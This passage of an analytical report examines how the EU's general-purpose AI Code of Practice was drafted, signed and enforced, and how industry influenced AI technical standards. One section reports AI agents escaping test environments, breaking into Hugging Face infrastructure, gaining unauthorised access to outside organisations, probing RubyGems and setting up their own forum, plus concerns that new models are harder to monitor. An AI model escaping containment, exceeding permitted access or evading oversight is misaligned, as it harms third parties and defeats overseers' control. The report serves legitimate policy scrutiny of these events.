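| Evaluation by outsiders before release | Proposed, with little detail | Required if the model may pose new risks or the provider lacks expertise | Required for all identified systemic risks, unless the model is comparable to a safe one | Required, unless the model is comparably safe or the provider can't find an evaluator |

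### Illegal discrimination

The law firm RPC's summary, *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, lists large-scale discrimination against individuals, communities or societies among the first draft's systemic risks. The second draft limited this to illegal discrimination. The drafters were thinking of a biased model that makes important decisions about large numbers of people, or that passes its bias on to the many products built on it.

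For every systemic risk it identified, a company had to define a level it considered unacceptable and explain how it would stay below that level. In the third draft, the drafters made such levels compulsory only for the risks on this list.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies had coordinated their positions, which is likely, although they could also have copied from the same trade association. Even if they did coordinate, that doesn't show that they persuaded the drafters. The papers containing the request went to national governments, and the investigation doesn't establish whether they reached the chairs. Both companies were also invited to the provider workshops and could have made the same request there.

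The drafters gave a different explanation in the European Commission's full third draft. They had narrowed the list to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and thought that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt better with the risks they had removed. The phrase comes from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The argument is serious, because a crude model can reject job applicants for their sex as easily as an advanced one can, and the Act has separate rules for hiring software. Even the second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, not its capabilities. In a note in that draft, the AI Office warned that "systemic risk" needed one meaning for all providers, whether or not they signed, and that the list might belong in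 official guidelines. The office was therefore uneasy about the list, though not necessarily about discrimination, before the companies attacked the second draft.

Still, the definition didn't require the change. It also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which fairly describes one model's bias turning up in thousands of products. The same 13 people had used the same definition in November and December and included discrimination both times. They also kept harmful manipulation on the list, although the Act bans some manipulative AI elsewhere, so they didn't remove every risk that another rule covered.

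The most likely account is that the drafters were already somewhat open to the companies' position. The companies' objection prompted them to look at the definition again, and the definition gave them a defensible reason to agree. The published record does not rule out that the drafters might have come to the same conclusion without Google and Microsoft.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, to express "great concern" about the change. Civil society groups also wrote to her. They got some of what they wanted. The final text names four risks for particular attention, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them. But the European Commission's *Code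 of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires companies to use a broader set of risk types, including risks to fundamental rights, when they look for systemic risks. The third draft had listed these only for "potential consideration".

A company therefore has to consider whether its model could cause systemic discrimination, but the company itself makes the first judgement. The drafters thought the Code could leave out discrimination partly because of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus has since postponed.

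### Copyright checks on other people's data

AI companies collect some training data with web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, and get the rest from third parties. The Code's first draft would have required them to check a third party's data before signing a contract for it, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

Under the check described in the second draft, a company would make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier about the data's copyright status and whether the supplier had lawful access to it. The company would then consider whether these assurances were plausible. If the assurances weren't sufficient, it would examine random samples. It would keep records of all this, but it wouldn't have to check every work.

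Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and reverse the burden of proof. The second draft did require more paperwork, but the claim about the burden of proof was overstated, because keeping records of its checks doesn't force a company to prove its innocence whenever an author accuses it of infringement. In a paper sent to the Swedish government, Business Europe, an employers' federation, called copyright the code's "make or break" chapter. One participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

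The third draft only required companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever crawled the data had respected robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. They could do this by looking at the supplier's website. The drafters wrote that they had kept the core elements of the copyright section in a simpler and clearer form, but this understates the change, because they had removed the assurances and the sampling. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by Slaughter and May, a law firm that works for business, also treats this as a narrowing.

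The final text doesn't contain even the weaker version. A company that signs must make its own crawlers obey robots.txt, but it doesn't have to find out whether a supplier's crawlers did. Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* think unlawful material can therefore get into training data unnoticed. Authors can still sue if they discover that a company used their work, but discovering this is often difficult.

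The legal explanation is weaker here than for discrimination. The Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law and mentions opt-outs "in particular", so checks on suppliers would easily have fitted within it. The drafters removed these checks, as the companies wanted, although authors and publishers wanted to keep them. Of the three provisions, this one gives the best evidence of company influence, but that evidence still doesn't include a document showing why the drafters removed the checks.

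Some other copyright measures became weaker and others stricter. Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain and is not a natural ally of publishers, criticised the third draft because it no longer required companies to publish how they respected opt-outs, only to take reasonable measures to help rightsholders find out. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the third draft required "best efforts" to respect certain machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt, whereas the final text requires companies to respect them. The rule against crawling pirate sites became firmer but covers fewer sites. The same law firm thinks it became slightly weaker, because it now covers only sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers, while the lawyers cited by Digital Watch think it became stricter, because companies must now actually exclude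 those sites.

The third draft still required companies to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of their models in their terms and conditions, with an exception for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly reports that this ban was replaced by reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. That weaker wording replaced a different measure, under which companies would have made their best efforts to stop models from reproducing training material.

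### Evaluation by outsiders

The Act lets providers evaluate their own models, which was one of the companies' clearest successes in 2023, but the Code partly reversed this.

After the first draft, some participants asked for stricter rules on outside evaluation, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. According to the second draft, providers objected that there weren't yet enough qualified evaluators, that the rule could turn into a system of official approval before release, and that outside evaluation might be unnecessary and onerous. The concern about too few evaluators was reasonable in 2024.

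In response, the drafters limited the duty to companies that couldn't show their model posed no more risk than models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. A company that couldn't find a qualified evaluator could do the work internally and explain why. Companies would also be free to disagree with an evaluator's recommendations, so evaluators would have no veto over a release.

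The third draft was tougher in some ways. It required outsiders to assess every systemic risk that the company had identified, unless the model was at least as safe as one already on the market. A company could use its own earlier model for this comparison. To qualify for the exemption, the new model could have no additional capabilities and could not score higher than the older one on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company releasing the most capable model in the world would struggle to meet those conditions, so the exemption was more useful to companies with less capable models.

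Companies also got some concessions. The duty would start only in November 2025, and they could turn down evaluators who wouldn't protect their trade secrets. If they found no suitable evaluator, they had to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

The final text kept the duty to use outside evaluators, with exemptions for comparably safe models and for companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what companies must provide, including adequate access to a model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators mustn't depend on the company financially. The think tank interface had asked for a stricter rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only if a four-week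 search for an evaluator failed.

This outcome doesn't fit the claim that the drafters simply gave the companies what they asked for. It also counts against the claim that they kept strictly to the Act. No article of the Act requires outside evaluation, so the drafters relied on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. They could have cited the lack of an article as a reason to drop the duty.

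### Changes the drafters credited to companies

The drafters explained many of their changes in notes, a few of which directly show the influence of providers. The second draft would have required companies to assess, six months after releasing a model, whether they had followed their own safety framework. The drafters dropped this assessment in the third draft because "many stakeholders, in particular providers" thought it would create too much paperwork. They kept a smaller version for when a company updates its report on a model, which it has to do only if the risks have changed materially.

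An earlier change was better justified. The first draft required a company's report to the AI Office to match the one it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents pointed out that legal departments might then insist on approving research into risks before staff could start it. The drafters accepted this point and instead asked companies to give the reasoning behind their release decisions. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2022, that a badly written rule can discourage companies from studying misuse.

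Some requirements got stricter, however. The second draft required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The third set deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, and the final text keeps them. A company has two days to report that its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten to report a death. These deadlines also apply if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The final text also requires companies to keep incident records for five years, up from at least 12 months in the second draft.

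### Private meetings before publication

Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft. The chairs then worked on the final text in private. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), an opinion piece published in June, accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showing the latest version only to them. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society. The article doesn't list the meetings or explain how they knew about them, but Nemitz's former job gives the accusation some weight.

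Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission weakened its own position by treating signatures from large companies as the test of the Code's success. A company could then get concessions by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant made the same point to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that officials didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission should have been willing to approve a stricter Code without the companies' signatures, since they would have had to comply with the Act anyway to sell in Europe.

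They are right about the law, but they understate how hard it would have been for the AI Office to manage without the large companies' signatures. If those companies had refused to sign, the office would have been embarrassed and would have had to examine each one's alternative way of complying, and it had few people to do this.

The Commission may also have wanted a lighter Code for its own reasons, in which case companies needed less influence over the drafters to get one. EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, points out that the Code had to put into practice a law from the previous Commission, while the new one wanted to cut red tape. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it wouldn't create "any extra burden". The American government also complained about the Code, but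 its letter became public in late April, after the third draft.

The lawmakers who wrote the Act pressed in the opposite direction, urging the Commission not to let the Code weaken the law, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs, said afterwards that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that providers had also "obtained important concessions".

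The final text supports both parts of his statement. During the months when the companies reportedly had private access, the check on third-party data disappeared, but fundamental rights became more firmly established in the text, some of the copyright opt-outs became binding on signatories, and outside evaluation stayed in. The removal of the data check best fits Nemitz and Oueslati's accusation, because companies had opposed the check from the start and it disappeared after the other participants had lost their chance to comment.

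## Signing or refusing the Code, and being supervised under it

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before companies' legal duties began. It set no formal deadline for signing, and companies can still sign today, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August so that it would know who intended to follow the Code. To sign, a company sends the AI Office a form completed by a senior executive or someone else with the authority to bind the company.

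### What a signature does

According to the European Commission's published answers to questions about signing, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. The AI Office then focuses on whether the company is following the Code, so the company shouldn't have to justify its whole approach. The Commission also promised that if a signatory didn't put every measure in place straight away, the AI Office would initially assume good faith and help it catch up.

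A company that doesn't sign the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Suppose two companies are about to release equally powerful models, and only one has signed the Code. The signatory hires an independent evaluator, as the Code requires, and tells the AI Office it has done so. The other company uses its own staff. This may be legal, since no article of the Act requires outside evaluation, but the company has to persuade the AI Office that its tests were good enough.

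Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The Code carries no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow it fully and still break the Act if the drafters left something out. A signatory can also withdraw at any time.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including five of the seven frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The other 16 are Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission lists xAI separately, for the safety and security chapter only. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

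The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies the safety chapter constrains, because the chapter is relevant only to the few that develop models with systemic risk. Other companies may still sign it.

Eight days after the Code came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He added that this overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

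Kaplan had a point that the Code goes beyond the Act, at least on outside evaluation, which the drafters could base only on a recital. His complaint about uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign. A signatory knows which measures the Commission has accepted as adequate, whereas Meta has to find out whether the Commission will accept its alternatives.

By signing one chapter, xAI avoided promising to follow the Code's copyright measures, but Article 53 still requires it to have a copyright policy.

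OpenAI had already said that it would sign once the Code was ready. Google and Microsoft had opposed the copyright measures during the drafting but also signed in full, presumably because they wanted the easier route to compliance. Dislike of the text therefore can't fully explain why Meta refused.

### The signature as a bargaining chip

While the Code was being drafted, a company could hint that it might not sign and hope for a softer text, as Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati complained in June 2025. The Commission needed the large companies' signatures to show that the Act was workable, and for the first year it would have had no power to demand documents from any that refused to sign.

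The threat was weaker than it sounded, though, because Meta still has to meet the same legal requirements as Google and has to explain more about how it does so. Meta's refusal also did no obvious damage to the Code. Still, standing firm would have been a risk for the Commission, because in the spring of 2025 it couldn't know how many companies would carry out the threat, and five refusals would have been much harder to cope with than one.

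The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, which means by about July 2027, and if the text changes, the Office will invite signatories to sign again. The companies could then bargain as they did before, by threatening to refuse the new version or withdraw from the old one. Their position should be weaker than in 2025, because the AI Office can now demand information from any provider and examine its models.

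Signatories can also influence how the Code works between reviews. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help ensure everyone applies the Code consistently. A company that cares how the AI Office interprets a vague measure may find the taskforce more useful than the lighter paperwork.

### A year without enforcement powers

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that, for the year before its enforcement powers began, the Commission planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists who could send the AI Office "qualified alerts" about dangerous models. But the Commission didn't announce the panel's 60 members until June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then the year was almost over, so the panel can't have done much to fill the enforcement gap.

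The AI Office mostly worked through informal contact with the companies during this period. Mätzler called its approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he saw this supervision from the companies' side.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It titled them "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading given how much the office asked for.

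Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave more detail in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. She didn't name them or say how many there were, but explained that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. It wanted to know:

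- how they protect a model against theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other questions were about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that either hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. A year after the duty to publish a summary took effect, many developers had published only a sketchy one or none at all.

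This seems to be the source of the figure of "dozens of companies" in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Most of the companies known to have received a request got it because of copyright, although the headline links the requests to the summer's safety incidents.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing to provide information is itself an offence, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model was unsafe. The Commission's heavier powers come next, and range from evaluating the model to ending its sale in the EU and fining the company for breaking the Act's other duties. By early December 2026, the Commission's publicly known steps hadn't gone beyond requests for information.

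### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the AI Office. Separately, that summer, Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

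Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October. However, the topics Virkkunen described that month closely match those of August, so the companies may have received their first questions earlier.

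In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters beyond the incidents because the Code relies heavily on companies being able to tell what their models are doing.

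On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

### Which incidents must a company report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not everything else its agents had done. In September, independent security researchers revealed that these agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

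The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum for themselves. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

This view may be right. The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and it is unclear how bad an incident must be to qualify. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the company may have had nothing to report. But the AI Office can't judge doubtful cases for itself unless it hears about them, and here it depended on outsiders to uncover one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future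 may fall outside the duty.

In response to the criticism, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal procedure for reporting incidents faster. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on a model to report problems, so it no longer has to rely entirely on the developer.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

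On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when their models got out. On this reading, the Commission has no case against them, however serious the damage.

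People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything a company did before release.

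The Commission's argument seems stronger if a model involved was already on sale, because the exemption then wouldn't obviously apply as it might to an unreleased prototype. If the lawyers are right about prototypes, the Act's supervision starts only at release, although a model that can break into other organisations is dangerous as soon as a company starts testing it. The timing also complicates the Commission's case, because the RubyGems activity and the Hugging Face break-in both happened before its powers began on 2 August.

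### Is the AI Office too slow and too small?

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is far below the 160 staff Pour Demain wants for general-purpose models by 2030, although the two figures cover slightly different work.

The office does have help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, a scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser it has appointed for testing models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control and how well developers can monitor them, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Advisers can explain what a company's documents mean and suggest what to ask next, but they can't replace staff who work on one company's case for months.

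In their open letter, Pour Demain and its partners asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its requests by using the rest of its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' declarations, including their test results.

The criticism of the AI Office's capacity is more persuasive than the criticism of its pace. The office sent its first requests within three weeks, and if proceedings open in December or January, about five months will have passed since the Hugging Face incident became public. That isn't long for a case that may end in a very large fine and a court challenge. Sending requests sooner would also achieve little if the office can't check the answers it receives.

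### Energy use and the European Ombudsman

The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, including during development. The Code seems to excuse them from this in some cases. A Member of the European Parliament complained to the Commission, which replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and couldn't amend individual parts. The member then took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho.

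Anjinho opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy and to explain why it believed it couldn't assess individual elements of the Code. She asked for a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

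The inquiry also covers the Commission's unused power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give the Code "general validity" across the EU. The complainant wanted the Commission to use this power so that the Code would apply uniformly, and Anjinho asked what reasoning the Commission would follow in deciding whether to use it.

The dispute matters because a signatory that uses the Code's exception could still be breaking the Act. But the Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, so it might never ask them for the missing figures. The Code would then have reduced, in practice, a duty that Parliament and the Council had agreed on, without either voting to change it.

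The Commission's position is partly reasonable, because it would be unfair to rewrite the Code after companies had signed it and hold them to the new version. But this doesn't explain why the Commission couldn't have sent the Code back to the drafters before approving it. The Commission can also correct the problem at the next review.

### Is the Code really voluntary?

The Commission calls the Code voluntary, yet it warns that companies should expect more questions and more requests to examine their models if they don't sign. A critic could fairly say that companies don't have a free choice if the Commission makes refusing more unpleasant.

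Whether this criticism succeeds depends on why the Commission applies extra scrutiny. Its stated reason is that it will know less about a company that follows its own method, which is normal when nobody has checked that method yet. Similarly, taxpayers may have to produce receipts if they claim actual expenses instead of a standard deduction, but few people would call the standard deduction compulsory.

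The comparison no longer holds if the scrutiny continues after the company has given a full explanation. If Meta supplied a detailed gap analysis and the AI Office still sent it more requests than it sent to signatories with similar models, the extra requests would look like a penalty for refusing to sign. Outsiders can't yet check this because the Commission hasn't published a list of the companies it has questioned.

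Companies that signed the Code have still come under scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies facing possible investigations, both signed in full. The copyright requests went to companies that had failed to publish a summary or answer questions, and Virkkunen didn't mention signing as a criterion. This suggests that the AI Office looks more at what companies do than at whether they signed.

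Signing the Code is voluntary for a company like Meta, which can pay lawyers and engineers to design and defend another way of complying. It is less voluntary for a small developer, which may be unable to afford a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's and may sign because it has no practical alternative. Even Meta can't ignore the Code entirely, because the Commission suggests comparing the measures of companies that refused to sign with those in the Code.

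## Technical standards and the delay of the EU's high-risk rules

The Code of Practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two private standards bodies were due to finish these standards before August 2026, when the high-risk duties were to begin. The bodies fell behind, and the EU postponed the duties.

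Microsoft and Google have employees on the committee that writes the standards, and trade associations that represent large tech companies lobbied to delay the high-risk rules. Companies may therefore have contributed to the lateness of the standards, which justified the delay they wanted.

### How a legal duty becomes a technical requirement

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. It sent one for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and a revised one in 2025. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The two had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission left out the third European standards body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought that American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it.

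Experts in the committee's working groups write the drafts. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote on the draft. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they don't write the text or vote.

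The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a company the presumption of conformity only once that reference is published. Parliament or a national government can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Standards are voluntary, but few companies will want to do without the presumption of conformity. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised the practical importance of standards. In the 2016 case James Elliott Construction, it ruled that they form part of EU law, although private bodies write them, and said that the Commission must subject that work to "detailed monitoring".

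This system began in the 1980s with product safety. A standard for toys might limit how quickly a material burns, which a laboratory can measure. Two researchers quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights as well.

### An example: bias in hiring software

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. That phrase is too vague for an engineer to test. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should be worded to leave no room for arbitrary choices, include tests that other people can reproduce, and set requirements for the product itself rather than for the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

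Here is an invented clause that would meet these criteria. The provider runs its hiring software on applications from at least 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and measures the share of each group that the software wrongly rejects. The two rates may differ by no more than three percentage points. If the software rejects 120 of 1,000 women and 70 of 1,000 men, the rates are 12% and 7%, so it fails. Anyone with the same software and applications would get the same result. The minimum sample matters because with only 100 people in each group, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance.

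Choosing the numbers is difficult because the Act doesn't specify whether the limit should be three points or six, or whether to compare qualified applicants who were rejected or the share of all applicants invited to an interview. A product can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Engineers can calculate both, but their training doesn't equip them to decide which is fairer. The article *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see for standards bodies, which can either settle such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or look for a consensus that may not exist.

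A committee can avoid the argument by writing a clause about procedure, such as one requiring the provider to document how it looked for bias and what it did about it. People with different interests can agree on this more easily, and an inspector can check the documents. But the software with the five-point gap could pass under such a clause. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, made this criticism to Corporate Europe Observatory. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

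For some duties, such as keeping logs, following a procedure is enough to meet the law. But a standard on bias would be more useful if it required companies to measure and report bias, rather than only describe their efforts to reduce it, even if the committee couldn't agree on a limit.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed the requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

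### Who sits on the committee, and who pays them

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom other members identified, and added a few from conference biographies and similar pages.

The report found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft had four current employees on the list and Google at least one, and several others had recently left the two companies. IBM and Huawei had four each. The report names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Mistral, so among the frontier companies, it is mainly the older and larger ones that use this channel.

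The Commission said at the time that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least a quarter of them. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that this skewed the result, but it was too confident, since consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work. Still, several insiders thought the list looked accurate, and officials agreed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority.

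A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a group within the committee had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many members answered.

The two figures may differ because the membership changed, but they may also be compatible. A self-employed consultant could easily answer "independent", whereas Corporate Europe Observatory would count them among the consultancies. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample falls from 55% to 38%. The dispute is therefore partly about whom the consultants represent, and they don't have to disclose their clients.

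A head count is a crude measure of influence because the national bodies have the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and put its case in each. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Insiders also said that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national body agreed, but can do a lot to shape it beforehand.

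Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel, and the national bodies charge membership fees. Charities find these expenses much harder to afford than Microsoft does. The EU partly makes up for this by funding four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not just AI standards. They can speak in the working groups but cannot vote.

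They do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help more people take part, and a group within the committee reviews the newsletter's contents.

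The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. These are good reasons to have many engineers from industry on the committee, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because that isn't an engineering question.

### Standards and practices from outside the EU

JTC 21 drew on international work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and European bodies often adopt international standards. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was working on in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, two of them for Microsoft.

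The best-documented dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, edited by a Microsoft employee, for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American tech companies pushed hard for the EU to use it for the Act's quality management system requirement. A company that already followed it would then have had little new to do.

The Commission judged ISO 42001 unsuitable. In the standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to a small group of customers who are unlikely to sue, it does them serious harm but may pose little risk to the bank. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required.

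The companies therefore lost on the main point, which counts against the idea that they control the committee. But the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year. Some participants suspected large tech companies of stalling on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and companies that sell worldwide have a legitimate reason to want one standard instead of two.

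Companies also develop common practices for the most capable models in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what a safety framework should contain. Its members also share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

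The Forum is not a standards body, and following its advice gives no presumption of conformity. It could still have influence because of how legislators word rules on frontier AI. Article 55 of the Act requires tests that reflect the "state of the art", and when only a few companies run such tests, their published methods largely define what that is.

Safety frameworks show how a company practice can become law. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Developers are now expected to have one under both the EU's Code and California's SB 53. The Forum deserves little of the credit, since its members had begun writing frameworks separately. The EU's drafters added measures that the companies had resisted, such as outside evaluation. Still, the companies chose the basic form, in which each developer sets its own risk thresholds and explains how it will stay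 below them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

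European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found this position difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

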